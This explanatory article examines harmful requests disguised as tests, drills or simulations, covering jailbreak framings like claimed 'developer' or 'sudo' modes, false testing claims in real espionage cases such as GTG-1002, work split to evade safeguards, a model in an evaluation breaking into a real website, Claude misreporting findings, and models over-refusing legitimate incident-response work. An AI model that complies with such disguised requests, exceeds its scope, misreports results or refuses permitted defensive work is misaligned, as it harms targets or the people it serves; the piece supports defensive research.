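# Detecting harmful requests disguised as testing, quality assurance or special scenarios

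## What a disguised test request is

Providers of AI chatbots and coding assistants usually prohibit their systems from producing working malware, phishing messages and tools for flooding a website. Some people try to obtain this material anyway by falsely presenting the request as a software test, a security check, a drill or a simulation. Testers, security staff and trainers send genuine requests in much the same words every day, so a detector has to catch the false requests without blocking the genuine ones.

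Two people ask a coding assistant for a script that creates several hundred accounts on a website. One runs the website and wants to know whether its sign-up page can handle many people registering at once. The other wants to fill someone else's service with fake accounts, but writes that he is testing his own sign-up page. The script is the core request, the content or action that remains once the reasons and circumstances are removed. The remark about testing is the framing, the part of a request that gives why, for whom or in what setting the sender wants the output. By calling the page his own, he also makes an authorization claim, a statement, verified or not, that the sender or the action has permission. The site owner has sent a genuine test request, while the other man has sent a disguised request, because the rules prohibit the script for his use and his framing hides that use.

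A sign-up script is not objectionable in itself, so whether it is prohibited depends on who is asking. Other underlying requests are prohibited for everyone. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists help with biological weapons among the things its models must refuse regardless of instructions. A detector can ignore a testing claim attached to such a request, because the claim doesn't change whether the request is allowed. Detection is difficult when the underlying request is allowed for some people but not others.

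### Three kinds of framing

The sender can claim that the AI system is being tested, that another system is being tested, or that the setting is special and the usual consequences do not follow. Each claim has several common forms.

| Subject of the claim | Form | Honest work it imitates | Prohibited content or automation sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system | Developer or maintenance mode | Engineers running a model with changed settings | Anything the rules exclude, on any subject |
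| The AI system | Check of its filter | Red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weak points | The text or code that the filter exists to stop |
| The AI system | Call for test data | Collecting examples for a spam or abuse filter | Scam messages, abuse or malicious code in bulk |
| Another system | Penetration test | An attack that the system's owner has ordered, to find weaknesses | A break-in to a system whose owner has ordered nothing |
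| Another system | Load test | Measuring how much traffic one's own server can take | A tool for knocking a service offline |
| Another system | Quality-assurance automation | Scripts that repeat sign-ups, purchases or posts after each software change | Fake accounts, spam or bulk buying |
| Another system | Capture-the-flag exercise | Competitions on machines made vulnerable on purpose | A working attack on a live machine |
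| The setting | Drill | Phishing exercises that employers run on their own staff | A phishing message for real victims |
| The setting | Training course | Teaching material for security or police staff | Instructions for the crime that the course covers |
| The setting | Simulation | Attack exercises in a closed environment | A plan or an automated action that also works outside it |

A claimed developer mode is the easiest of these for a provider to deal with, because the provider runs the system and knows whether such a mode exists. An engineer who wants to change a model's settings has better means than a chat message. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, Claude should be wary of unverified text in a user's message that claims to come from Anthropic or the operator (the business whose product runs on the model), and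 of giving it more trust than it would give the user. Claude can be less wary if the text asks for more caution, since it would follow that request from anyone. Requests for test data are harder to deal with, because people who build abuse filters do need abusive examples and may well ask for them through an ordinary account.

When the claim concerns another system, its truth usually depends on whether the requester owns that system or has permission to test it, which the model cannot see. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could help someone fix the code or break into a system. On the program's help page, OpenAI limits the work it supports to systems that the customer owns, operates or has explicit authorization to test. The rule is clear, but the message seldom contains the facts needed to apply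 it.

Someone who presents a request as a drill or a simulation is making a claim about consequences, namely that the output will stay within the exercise. But the output can be used elsewhere, and a phishing message good enough for a staff exercise is good enough for a fraud. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get a model past its rules. It classes a related device as "benign context framing", with examples that include requests posing as academic research or a controlled experiment. It puts claims of administrator or developer status in a different family, privilege escalation. This separation is useful to a detector because the two leave different traces in the text, although one message can contain both.

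A disguised test request differs from indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in a web page, email or file that a model will later process. In an injection attack, the user may be honest. The defense is largely to give no authority to text that arrives as data, so a planted line announcing a test has no more authority than any other planted line. A disguised test request comes from the person entitled to give instructions, so the model has to judge whether that person's stated purpose is true.

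### The "developer mode" prompts of 2022 and 2023

Users began sharing jailbreaks soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 of them, posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets, and grouped them by similarity of wording. One of the larger groups was built around the claim that ChatGPT was running in a developer mode. The prompts in this group appeared from February 8 to November 15, 2023 and averaged 934 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 555 for the whole collection. They usually combined the claim with several other techniques.

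Academic taxonomies from 2023 and 2024 separate claims about the model's status from claims about the sender's purpose. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) sorts 78 prompts into ten patterns. It classes "sudo mode", named after the Unix command that grants administrator rights, as privilege escalation and "research experiment" as pretending. Some form of pretending occurred in 97 percent of the prompts and privilege escalation in 18 percent, with many prompts counted under both. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines 448 prompts and lists "Research and Testing" as a separate pattern under disguised intent, for senders who say they are studying or testing what an AI can do.

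Neither list of ten patterns includes the claim that a website or network is being tested. Both teams collected prompts from places where people share tricks against chatbots, and a plain request for a load-testing script would rarely appear there. Training data drawn from these collections will therefore contain many prompts that invoke a developer mode and few that falsely claim a penetration test.

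The old prompts also became much less effective. When Shen and colleagues tried their test prompts on the November 6, 2023 version of ChatGPT, about 71 percent of the prompts succeeded less than one time in ten.

### Classifiers, scores and thresholds

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, here disguised requests and everything else. Most classifiers compute a score, such as a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the estimated chance that the request is disguised. The operator of the service sets a threshold, and the classifier flags every request that scores above it. The service can then refuse the flagged request, send it to a human reviewer, ask the sender a question or restrict the answer.

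Two errors are possible. A false positive is a flag on a legitimate request, such as the site owner's. A miss, or false negative, lets the flooder through. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and adds false positives, and raising it does the reverse, so the choice of threshold is a choice about which error costs more. Four rates describe the result:

- The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that the detector flags.
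- Recall is the share of disguised requests that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged requests that really are disguised.
- The base rate is the share of all incoming requests that are disguised, and precision depends heavily on it.

Where a false positive ends in the refusal of something the rules allow, the term is over-refusal.

In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) used public data to train several classifiers, combining the jailbreak prompts that Shen and Liu had collected with about 13,700 ordinary prompts. A logistic regression on word frequencies missed 15.1 percent of the jailbreaks. BERT, a small language model that they adapted to the task, missed 1.7 percent. They also tested the classifier on types of jailbreak left out of its training data, one type at a time. It caught all the "sudo mode" prompts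 but missed 8 percent of those that made an ethical appeal.

These figures are good, but they cover an easy part of the problem. Hawkins and colleagues note that prompts similar to "sudo mode" remained in the training data, and that "developer" is among the most common keywords in the jailbreak collection. None of the five types they held out was a claim to be testing another system. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, found that a filter built on a language model generally stopped requests with obvious signs of attack more often than requests resembling ordinary queries. A competent attacker would make a false load test resemble an ordinary query.

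### Why the text alone cannot settle it

Suppose the site owner and the flooder send identical messages. A classifier that receives only the text gives both messages the same score, so it flags both or neither, whatever the threshold. Randomizing the decision does not help, because both messages are then equally likely to be flagged. More training data or a larger model does not help either, because the input contains nothing that distinguishes the two senders. The flooder has every reason to copy an honest test request, and such requests are easy to copy.

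*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive refusals, pairs the same query with both a harmless and a malicious motive. Its codebook labels a request ambiguous when either reading is reasonable depending on context.

The wording of a request can help reveal its purpose when benign and malicious senders write differently. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 sets of prompts in which the task stays the same while the wording implies a benign, an ambiguous or a malicious purpose. A classifier can learn from such differences and will catch people who are careless or candid about what they want, but someone intent on deception will use the benign wording. Uppaal and colleagues also found that small changes in wording made models' behavior on the ambiguous versions unstable, so even an honest sender's result depends partly on how they happen to phrase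 the request.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a case involving OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse according to the apparent intent of a request. Given two prompts asking for the same calculations about igniting a pyrotechnic material, o3 refused the one that sounded slightly more sinister and answered the other in full, although any danger from the calculations was the same in both cases.

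A classifier that sees only the text can still judge the core request and estimate the risk across everyone who might send it. The criterion in OpenAI's revised policy on illicit behavior, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, is whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, which doesn't depend on who sent the message. To estimate risk across senders, Anthropic recommends imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message, because a model's answers work more like policies than individual choices. Some tasks are dangerous enough to decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse them, while others are fine even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small.

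A rough formula makes the reasoning explicit. Let *q* be the share of senders of a given text who would misuse the answer, *B* the average benefit to each of the others, and *H* the average harm from each misuse, counting only harm that the answer adds to what the sender could have done anyway. Answering everyone does more good than refusing everyone when

(1 − *q*) × *B* > *q* × *H*.

If 50 of the 1,000 people who send the sign-up request intend to flood a stranger's site, then *q* is 0.05, and answering is worthwhile as long as the harm from one misuse is less than 19 times the benefit of one honest use. A perfectly calibrated classifier would give all 1,000 messages a score of 0.05 and could not identify any of the 50. The service receiving the requests can still do better than answering everyone or refusing everyone if it finds an answer that helps the 950 and is of little use to the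 rest, such as a script that runs only against a local test copy of the site.

In practice nobody knows *q* exactly, and false claims raise it for the very texts that get good results. Anthropic argues that a person who supplies false context takes on at least part of the responsibility for the harm. That seems right about blame, but it doesn't help the service that receives the false context.

### Where a service can check

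A service can check for harmful requests at more than one stage. Before the model answers, a guard model (a separate model that classifies requests or answers as allowed or prohibited) can score the request. This is the earliest stage at which the service can stop a harmful request, but it is also when the least evidence is available.

A monitor can follow the model's output as it is generated and interrupt it. This matters most for agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as running code or filling in forms. When an agent requests to create accounts at a particular web address, the request shows the target, which the opening message may have left out.

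Once the answer is complete, a checker can examine it together with the request. *Verifying Intent and Harm* (2026) argues for this joint check because signs of bad intent tend to appear in the prompt, while the usable harm appears in the response. For example, a harmless-looking request for test data may produce a finished phishing kit. The identical-text argument still applies, however, because if both senders receive the same script, the checker has the same request and answer to examine in each case.

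The last place to look is the account's history over many messages and days. Giarrusso and colleagues collected 1,364 adversarial conversations with an average of 2.95 adversarial prompts each, and they stress that intent in such exchanges is often spread over turns that each look harmless. An account's history can also contain facts that no single message does. For example, the site owner's scripts keep running against one domain, which the provider may be able to confirm outside the conversation is hers, while the flooder's scripts run against someone else's domain and perhaps a different one next week.

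## Documented cases of false testing claims

Most public accounts of false testing claims come from the companies whose models received them. Anthropic and Google each described a case in November 2025 and linked the senders to China. Reports from 2026 describe several more senders who misrepresented their work without quite claiming to run a test, and two genuine tests that reached real systems.

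### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese and state-sponsored. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

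The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using it for defensive testing. This presented the work as penetration testing, but working for a security firm does not give someone the system owner's permission. Anthropic mentions no client or document that the operators offered to support their claim.

The group wanted help with every stage of a break-in, from mapping a network to collecting passwords and copying out data. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, along with its own software, which divided each attack into small technical tasks for separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the false job gave an innocent reason for it. The instance doing the task could not see the rest of the attack, including facts that might have contradicted that reason, such as the number of unrelated organizations under attack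 at once.

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while the operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. Claude's steps included creating a backdoor account and sorting the stolen data by intelligence value. By that stage the work no longer fitted the claim of testing, because a tester working for the owner might show that an outsider could reach the database but would have no reason to rank its contents for a spy agency. Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

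Anthropic says the false story kept the operators undetected long enough to launch the campaign. The volume and persistence of their activity eventually exposed them. At the campaign's peak, they sent thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second. Anthropic then spent ten days tracing the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organizations.

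Anthropic is a good source on the false claim, because it could read what the operators typed and how Claude replied, but a weaker one on who the operators were and what happened inside the victims' networks. The published report names no victims, reproduces no prompts and lists no technical traces, such as network addresses or file signatures, that other defenders could look for in their own records. Outsiders therefore cannot check the attribution or the number of break-ins. The 80 to 90 percent figure is Anthropic's own estimate, based on the pace and volume of requests. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject, since the report recommends AI for cyber defense.

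### Google's capture-the-flag case

The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), a report by Google's threat intelligence group, describes an attacker with links to China who used the Gemini model throughout a hacking campaign. The attacker asked Gemini to identify vulnerabilities on a system that was already compromised, and Gemini declined to give a detailed answer. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, and Gemini returned information that could help someone exploit the system.

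The attacker seems to have learned from the exchange. Later requests used the same claim to get help with phishing, exploiting particular software and email services, and web shells, which are scripts that let an intruder run commands on a web server. Some of these requests fit the claim poorly. A phishing message is of little use in a competition on deliberately vulnerable machines, so comparing the request with the claim gave some reason for doubt even where the claim alone sounded plausible.

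The first two requests are close to a controlled comparison, because the attacker apparently wanted the same thing both times and changed only the framing. However, Google does not publish the two requests in full, and the second may also have been narrower or less explicit than the first. Google also does not say how often the claim failed. The case shows that Gemini sometimes gave help it had just refused after the attacker made a capture-the-flag claim, but it does not measure the claim's effect.

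Repeating a refused request with a new justification is a useful warning sign, but it can be detected only if the earlier message is available. An honest competitor who forgot to mention the competition would also do this. Google acknowledges the difficulty, noting that the prompts would have been benign if a real participant had sent them.

Google does not explain how it first noticed this attacker. It disabled the attacker's accounts and other assets and strengthened its classifiers and the model, but did not report how these changes affected genuine competitors. As with GTG-1002, the public must rely on the provider's claim about who the attacker was, but the account of the conversation is based on the provider's own records.

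The same report covers a false research claim by TEMP.Zagros, an Iranian state-sponsored group also known as Muddy Water. The group wanted help developing its own malware, including web shells and a command-and-control server, which an attacker uses to direct infected computers. After meeting refusals, its members claimed to be students working on a final university project or to be writing a paper on cybersecurity. Google does not make clear how much help the group got this way.

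In this case the group exposed itself by asking Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its command-and-control server and an encryption key. Google used these details to disrupt the wider campaign. A real student might submit a similar script for a course, but not one that connected to a server in use by a known espionage group. The script was decisive evidence only because Google could compare it with facts from outside the conversation.

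### Related claims in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes no case in which the sender plainly claimed to be running an authorized test, but several senders gave false or misleading accounts of their work, and one used language close to that of software quality assurance.

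That sender developed a platform that gave life scientists covert access to American AI models from regions where Anthropic offers no service. The developer wanted code that would send sensitive biology questions to other companies' models, which were more likely to answer them. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developer presented as a way to reduce over-refusal. Over-refusal is a real problem that many honest developers work on, so the description was plausible. The developer also had a real software test to check that the evasion worked. It submitted questions that Claude would normally refuse and failed if any of them reached Claude.

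In May 2026, before the coding requests, a classifier blocked a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application described civilian researchers but planned the work at a military institute, and this mismatch helped prompt an investigation that led to the platform. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator was back within days, and the coding requests came after that. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm. Outsiders can't assess the case independently because Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions and countries.

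Another group, GTG-84005, used Claude to build a commercial platform for manipulating elections, aimed mainly at Malaysia. The platform posed as a provider of tools for defensive cyber intelligence and countering disinformation, but it profiled voters, ran about a thousand fake accounts on X and produced false dossiers on an opposition politician and civil-society groups. Claude refused some requests, once after identifying a dossier as political defamation, and the user negotiated milder wording so the work could continue. Anthropic detected the account internally and traced it to a technology company in Istanbul. It does not say whether the claim of defensive work was meant for Claude, customers or both, so the case is weaker evidence about disguised requests.

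A third sender, GTG-17001, claimed to be a manufacturer in the American defense industry while drafting documents for an anti-torpedo weapon. Claude helped produce a technical proposal of more than 200 pages in Chinese and a specification written to win approval from a Chinese defense manufacturer. These were odd documents for an American manufacturer to request, and a checker who read the claim and the output together might have noticed. Anthropic discovered the activity during internal investigations into suspected weapons development. It believes the sender was connected with a Chinese defense manufacturer but could not identify which one.

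The September report also complicates the explanation of GTG-1002's success. An Iranian sender, GTG-30006, used Claude to develop surveillance malware and phishing pages by breaking the projects into ordinary-looking web-development requests. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when the sender spread the work over smaller sessions. Anthropic reports no testing claim in this case. It called role-play the key to winning Claude's cooperation in the GTG-1002 case, but that group had also divided its work. The GTG-30006 case suggests that dividing the work can be effective without a cover story, so the GTG-1002 case can't show how much the testing claim contributed.

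### Ordinary web automation

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, used automation closely resembling the sign-up script from the first section. Its bots registered accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. The group paid commercial services to solve the CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out), automated the email and identity checks, and stored the verified accounts for later operations. The case shows how criminals could use a sign-up script obtained through a false testing claim, but Anthropic does not report that the group described any of this as quality assurance.

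The claim may be missing because a request to automate a form looks so ordinary that the sender needed no excuse, or because the sender gave one that Anthropic did not think worth reporting. The published account does not include enough detail to tell.

The group used the tools of professional testing in its break-ins. It kept a scope file for each target and ran an open-source penetration-testing platform against live websites. In an authorized test, the scope records what the client has agreed to let the tester attack. The group controlled these files itself, so finding one in a session would not have been evidence of permission.

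### Genuine tests that reached real systems

Real testers can act much like intruders. On September 18, 2026, the security firm Hacktron announced that it had broken into OpenAI's internal systems with Claude's help. Its researchers were working under OpenAI's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. According to TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, they used a special version of Claude available to qualified security practitioners.

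The researchers wanted a working exploit for a flaw in how OpenAI's public help forum processed images. CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems* recounts that they first tried Claude Opus 4.8, which struggled to make the attack work reliably. The newer Claude Opus 5 produced a working version in about three hours against a local copy of the forum software. The researchers then used the exploit on the live forum and took over an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account. Neither news report suggests that they misled the model.

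Hacktron itself revealed the breach by reporting the flaw. OpenAI confirmed that the flaw was fixed within about 14 hours and paid a $6,500 reward, so both sides agree on the central facts. Hacktron also tried the underlying flaw on other companies' products. Its researchers said they sent thousands of images and repeatedly crashed the companies' image processors, and TechRadar quotes them as knowing of only one company, Shopify, that had detected the activity. Hacktron is the only source for that count.

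This work would have looked like an attack to a monitor that checked only technical behavior. The difference was that OpenAI had invited outside testers, which a provider can learn through a verified-access program but not from the exploit code. Even a real bounty covers only the work done under it. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the affiliate had also broken into and extorted. Anthropic reports the claim without confirming the payments.

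A test can also reach a real system when everyone involved is honest. Irregular, a security firm, was evaluating OpenAI models on capture-the-flag challenges in an environment it had accidentally left connected to the internet. The name of one fictional target matched a real domain, and the model broke into the real website, which it took for part of the exercise. It also found and used credentials to operate the site. OpenAI attributes the incident to the misconfiguration. Irregular had found no impact beyond the website's own data, although its audit was still under way. Checking the target's address could have stopped the break-in, but a detector trained to recognize deception would have found nothing to flag.

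### What revealed the misuse

When it is known how a disguised request was discovered, the companies never credit the wording of the claim. Sustained activity exposed GTG-1002. The chikungunya application drew attention because of the research it proposed and the institution behind it, and server details in a pasted script exposed the TEMP.Zagros campaign. The first clue to the capture-the-flag attacker Google reported is unknown, and Anthropic mentions only internal detections for the election platform. Suspicious wording may still have played a part, since companies have good reason to keep their detection methods private.

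Outside reports uncover some misuse. In its September report, Anthropic says it discovered a propaganda campaign in Kenya through a tip from OpenAI, and a Russian operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from an investigative group. Anthropic describes no false testing claim in either case.

These cases cannot show how common false testing claims are. The companies choose what to publish, and Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel it had found, not as typical misuse. Anthropic also analyzed a larger set of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. It found these accounts through automated safeguards and investigations, so the set is similarly limited because it leaves out misuse that nobody caught and all genuine testers.

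Suppose 100 of those accounts had falsely claimed to be testing. If 1,000 accounts had made that claim during the year, at least 10 percent of them would have been lying. If a million had made it, the known liars would be 0.01 percent. A detector's precision would be very different in the two cases, even though the number of banned accounts is the same.

The selection also affects which kinds of deception become visible. Someone who lies once, receives a short script and closes the account leaves almost no evidence for investigators, unlike an espionage campaign that runs for days across 30 targets. A detector built from the published cases would therefore have few examples of such brief deception to learn from.

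## What genuine testers need and what a stated purpose may change

A tester often needs only something that the system under test will treat as real, which can be harmless, whereas an attacker needs output that works against a real target. Harmless material of this kind, called a stand-in here, lets a service help honest senders while giving dishonest ones very little. Some kinds of testing have good stand-ins, but others have none.

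### Test material and its substitutes

| Work | What the tester needs | Stand-in | Where the stand-in falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data for a shop or database | Names, addresses and card numbers that the software accepts | Synthetic records and payment test cards | Faults that only messy real data brings out |
| Browser automation | A script that repeats a sign-up or purchase | A test copy of the site, with email addresses at a reserved domain | Parts of the live site that the copy lacks |
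| Load test | Heavy traffic at a known rate | Traffic against a copy of the server | A copy smaller than the live system |
| Phishing drill | A message that staff might believe | A page that records the click and discards any password | The message still has to be convincing |
| Antivirus check | A file that the scanner will catch | The EICAR test file | Measuring how well the scanner finds new malware |
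| Malware analysis | An explanation of a real sample | None | The sample is the subject of the work |
| Test set for content moderation | Abusive text with correct labels | The GTUBE string, for spam filters only | Measuring how well the filter recognizes abuse |
| Documentation of known abuse | An account that lets readers recognize it | A shortened example with disabled links | Engineers who have to reproduce the fault |

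The European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research publishes the EICAR file, a line of 68 characters that antivirus makers have agreed to detect as if it were a virus. It cannot spread or damage anything. An administrator who saves it on an office computer learns whether the scanner is running and whether the alert reaches the right person. GTUBE, the Generic Test for Unsolicited Bulk Email, is a similar test for spam filters that support it. Neither test shows how well a product detects new threats, because makers program their products to recognize the test itself.

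Payment companies publish card numbers that work only in their test systems. Some of these numbers trigger a declined payment, so a shop can check its error pages without charging anyone. Internet standards reserve example.com and every name ending in .test. Nobody can register these names, so if a faulty script sends email to one, it reaches no one. The evaluation by Irregular described earlier went wrong partly because a fictional target shared its name with a real domain, which could not have happened if the name had ended in .test.

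Testers who control a system also have less need for tools that get around its protections. The owner of a sign-up page can switch off the CAPTCHA on her test copy, so she rarely needs a tool that solves it. GTG-50020 had to pay for CAPTCHA solving because it did not control the sites where its bots registered. A company may still have an honest need for such a tool if it wants to test its own live page from outside with every protection turned on.

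A phishing drill can use a harmless substitute for the web page but not for the message. The employer can use a page that discards passwords, which protects staff who fall for the message. This does little to prevent misuse, because a fraudster can copy the message and change the link.

Malware analysts already have the malware they ask about. They want to know what it does, which addresses it contacts and how to remove it. Explaining a program that the sender already has usually helps an attacker less than writing a new one would, although someone who bought a broken tool might use the explanation to repair it.

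### Test sets for content moderation

Someone who builds a filter for abusive posts has to know how much abuse it catches. The test set therefore needs threats, slurs and scams as people write them, with misspellings, slang and hints that only the target would understand. A good score on harmless substitutes would not predict how the filter handles real abuse.

The builder can often get such text without asking a model to write it, because platforms have the posts they removed and researchers have published collections. Removed posts are a biased sample, since they include only what moderators or an older filter caught. Collections have the fewest examples of new slang, rare kinds of abuse and abuse in smaller languages, so a builder has the most reason to ask a model for those.

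OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, allows a model to classify, translate or summarize restricted or sensitive text that the user supplies. OpenAI mentions content moderation as a legitimate use, and argues that the user already has the text and that many other tools could transform it. The model may not add new disallowed material, even for research that seems legitimate or any other good cause.

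How much more a builder can get depends on the kind of abuse. OpenAI restricts ordinary insults by default, but a user can lift that restriction with an explicit instruction. No user or developer can lift the rule against hateful content about protected groups, although a model may refer to such content in a critical or educational context. That exception is better suited to a textbook, which might quote one slur and explain it, than to a test set, which needs hundreds of examples without comment.

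The boundary between transforming and producing content can also blur. OpenAI's list of permitted transformations includes paraphrasing, but a paraphrase of an abusive post can get past a filter that blocks the original. The filter's builder and a harasser both want such a paraphrase because it gives them a version of the post that the filter misses, which they didn't already have.

OpenAI's usage policies prohibit spamming and scamming, but the company regards these violations as hard to prevent through the model's behavior because they depend on what people do with the text afterwards. It therefore deals with them mainly through other parts of the service. A service that supplies scam examples can use reserved domains in the links and invented bank names in the text without making the examples less useful for testing. But a fraudster can easily replace both with real ones, so the service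 has to rely more on how many messages an account requests and what it knows about the account's owner.

### What an authorized security test settles beforehand

Security testers have an established way of agreeing on a test before it starts, a document called the rules of engagement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology included a template for it in its 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115). The document records which systems and network addresses the testers may attack and which they must leave alone, along with the schedule, the testers' names, the equipment they will use and the people to contact on both sides. It also sets out how to handle incidents and any data the testers come across, and the parties sign it.

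A professional tester can therefore easily name the target, its owner and the dates. A liar can invent these details, and GTG-50020 wrote its own scope files. The details are still useful because someone can check them, unlike a bare claim to be running a test. Missing paperwork proves little, since the woman who wants to test her own sign-up page has no client and is unlikely to have a contract.

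OpenAI has a similar arrangement for agents. An agent must keep to a scope shared with the user, and OpenAI suggests recording the tools it may use, the latest finishing time and the maximum cost. Every scope needs a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. The agent must not hack unless the applicable instructions explicitly authorize it. These rules protect the user from an agent that does more than they wanted, but they give less protection to the target's owner, because the user who authorizes the hacking may have no right to do so.

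The same gap affects simulations. OpenAI wants an agent to act as if its actions have real effects, even when it is probably in a test, unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. This default protects against an agent wrongly guessing that nothing is real, but not against a sender who falsely says the target is simulated, because that claim meets the exception.

### The refusals at Hugging Face

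Wrong refusals are harder to notice than misuse, since the sender usually goes elsewhere and nobody records the harm the refusal caused. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, published one case. In July 2026, an intruder entered part of its production systems through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system of unknown origin. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the incident had happened during an evaluation of its own models.

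The intruder left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face wanted AI agents to rebuild the timeline, extract traces that would help identify the intrusion, work out which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The company first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run), on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. It reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

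A stand-in would not have helped, because the responders had to understand the log itself. Much of the work was also mild by security standards. Summarizing a log and listing the addresses in it only transform text that the sender supplies, which OpenAI's published rules allow. Other parts, such as reverse-engineering an exploit, went further. Reverse-engineering produces an explanation that the log does not contain, which the responders needed but an attacker could also use. PromptArmor's *How OpenAI hacked Hugging Face*, a security vendor's account, quotes a technical report in which Hugging Face wrote that Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work and treated reverse-engineering an exploit like launching one.

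The disclosure does not name the commercial models, count the refusals or reproduce the requests, so outsiders cannot tell whether narrower requests would have succeeded. In a CNBC interview relayed by Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*, Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, confirmed that the safeguards could not distinguish defending from attacking, but added that the process was also slower and more expensive. Refusals may therefore not have been the only reason for the switch. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger sample of refusals from a student competition, where three models from 2024 refused 12.2 percent of 2,390 legitimate defensive requests.

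Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, but did not ask providers to drop their safeguards. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* quotes the technology consultant Lukasz Olejnik, who argues that restricting defenders while attackers keep access to capable models puts defenders at a disadvantage. He is right about tasks that open models can do, but his argument is weaker for tasks that only the best closed models can do, because refusing those tasks does deny attackers help.

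### A rule in three classes

A service can first sort core requests by what a stated purpose can change, and then consider whether a particular sender is honest.

Some requests, such as those for help with biological weapons or for sexual content involving minors, remain prohibited whatever the purpose.

Other requests are allowed only with a suitable purpose or authority. A tester hired by a server's owner may need a working exploit for that server, but using it without the owner's permission would be a crime. The rule for each kind of request has to specify which fact makes it acceptable, such as ownership of the server or the owner's permission. "Testing" is too vague, since attackers also test systems for weaknesses. A job at a security firm, which the GTG-1002 operators claimed to have, is not enough either.

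Everything else is allowed for anyone, including an explanation of how load tests work, the EICAR file, and a script that can run only on the sender's own computer. A detector that reacts to a testing claim in such a request can only hinder permitted use.

The level of detail in a request matters as much as its subject. Anyone may learn how phishing kits work, but a person who asks for a finished kit that imitates a named bank needs a reason and someone's permission. A service that sorts requests by topic alone would treat both requests the same way and misjudge one of them.

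### How OpenAI and Anthropic treat a claim

OpenAI also divides disallowed material into three groups, but defines them differently. Only sexual content involving minors is "prohibited", and a model may not even translate it when the user supplies the text. Restricted content includes detailed instructions for weapons and private information about people, and a model may only transform it when the user supplies the text. Sensitive content, such as gore, is acceptable in a suitable medical, historical or artistic setting. A good purpose can therefore justify producing sensitive content, but testers and researchers get no exception for restricted content.

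In one of OpenAI's examples, a message with system-level authority, which ranks above that of users and developers, announces a false safety-testing mode in which the model should ignore its policies. The model should still refuse prohibited content. OpenAI accepts that unrestricted models are useful for safety testing and red-teaming, but it does not want a publicly deployed model to become one because a message tells it to.

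A stated purpose can also count against the sender. Under OpenAI's rules, a model may calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who asks a geometry question, but must refuse the same calculation for someone who wants to know how much explosive to buy. If the intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should assume good intentions and help. Admitting a harmful purpose therefore affects the answer more than claiming a harmless one. This is sensible because few people falsely claim to be building a bomb, but it only catches people who reveal their intent.

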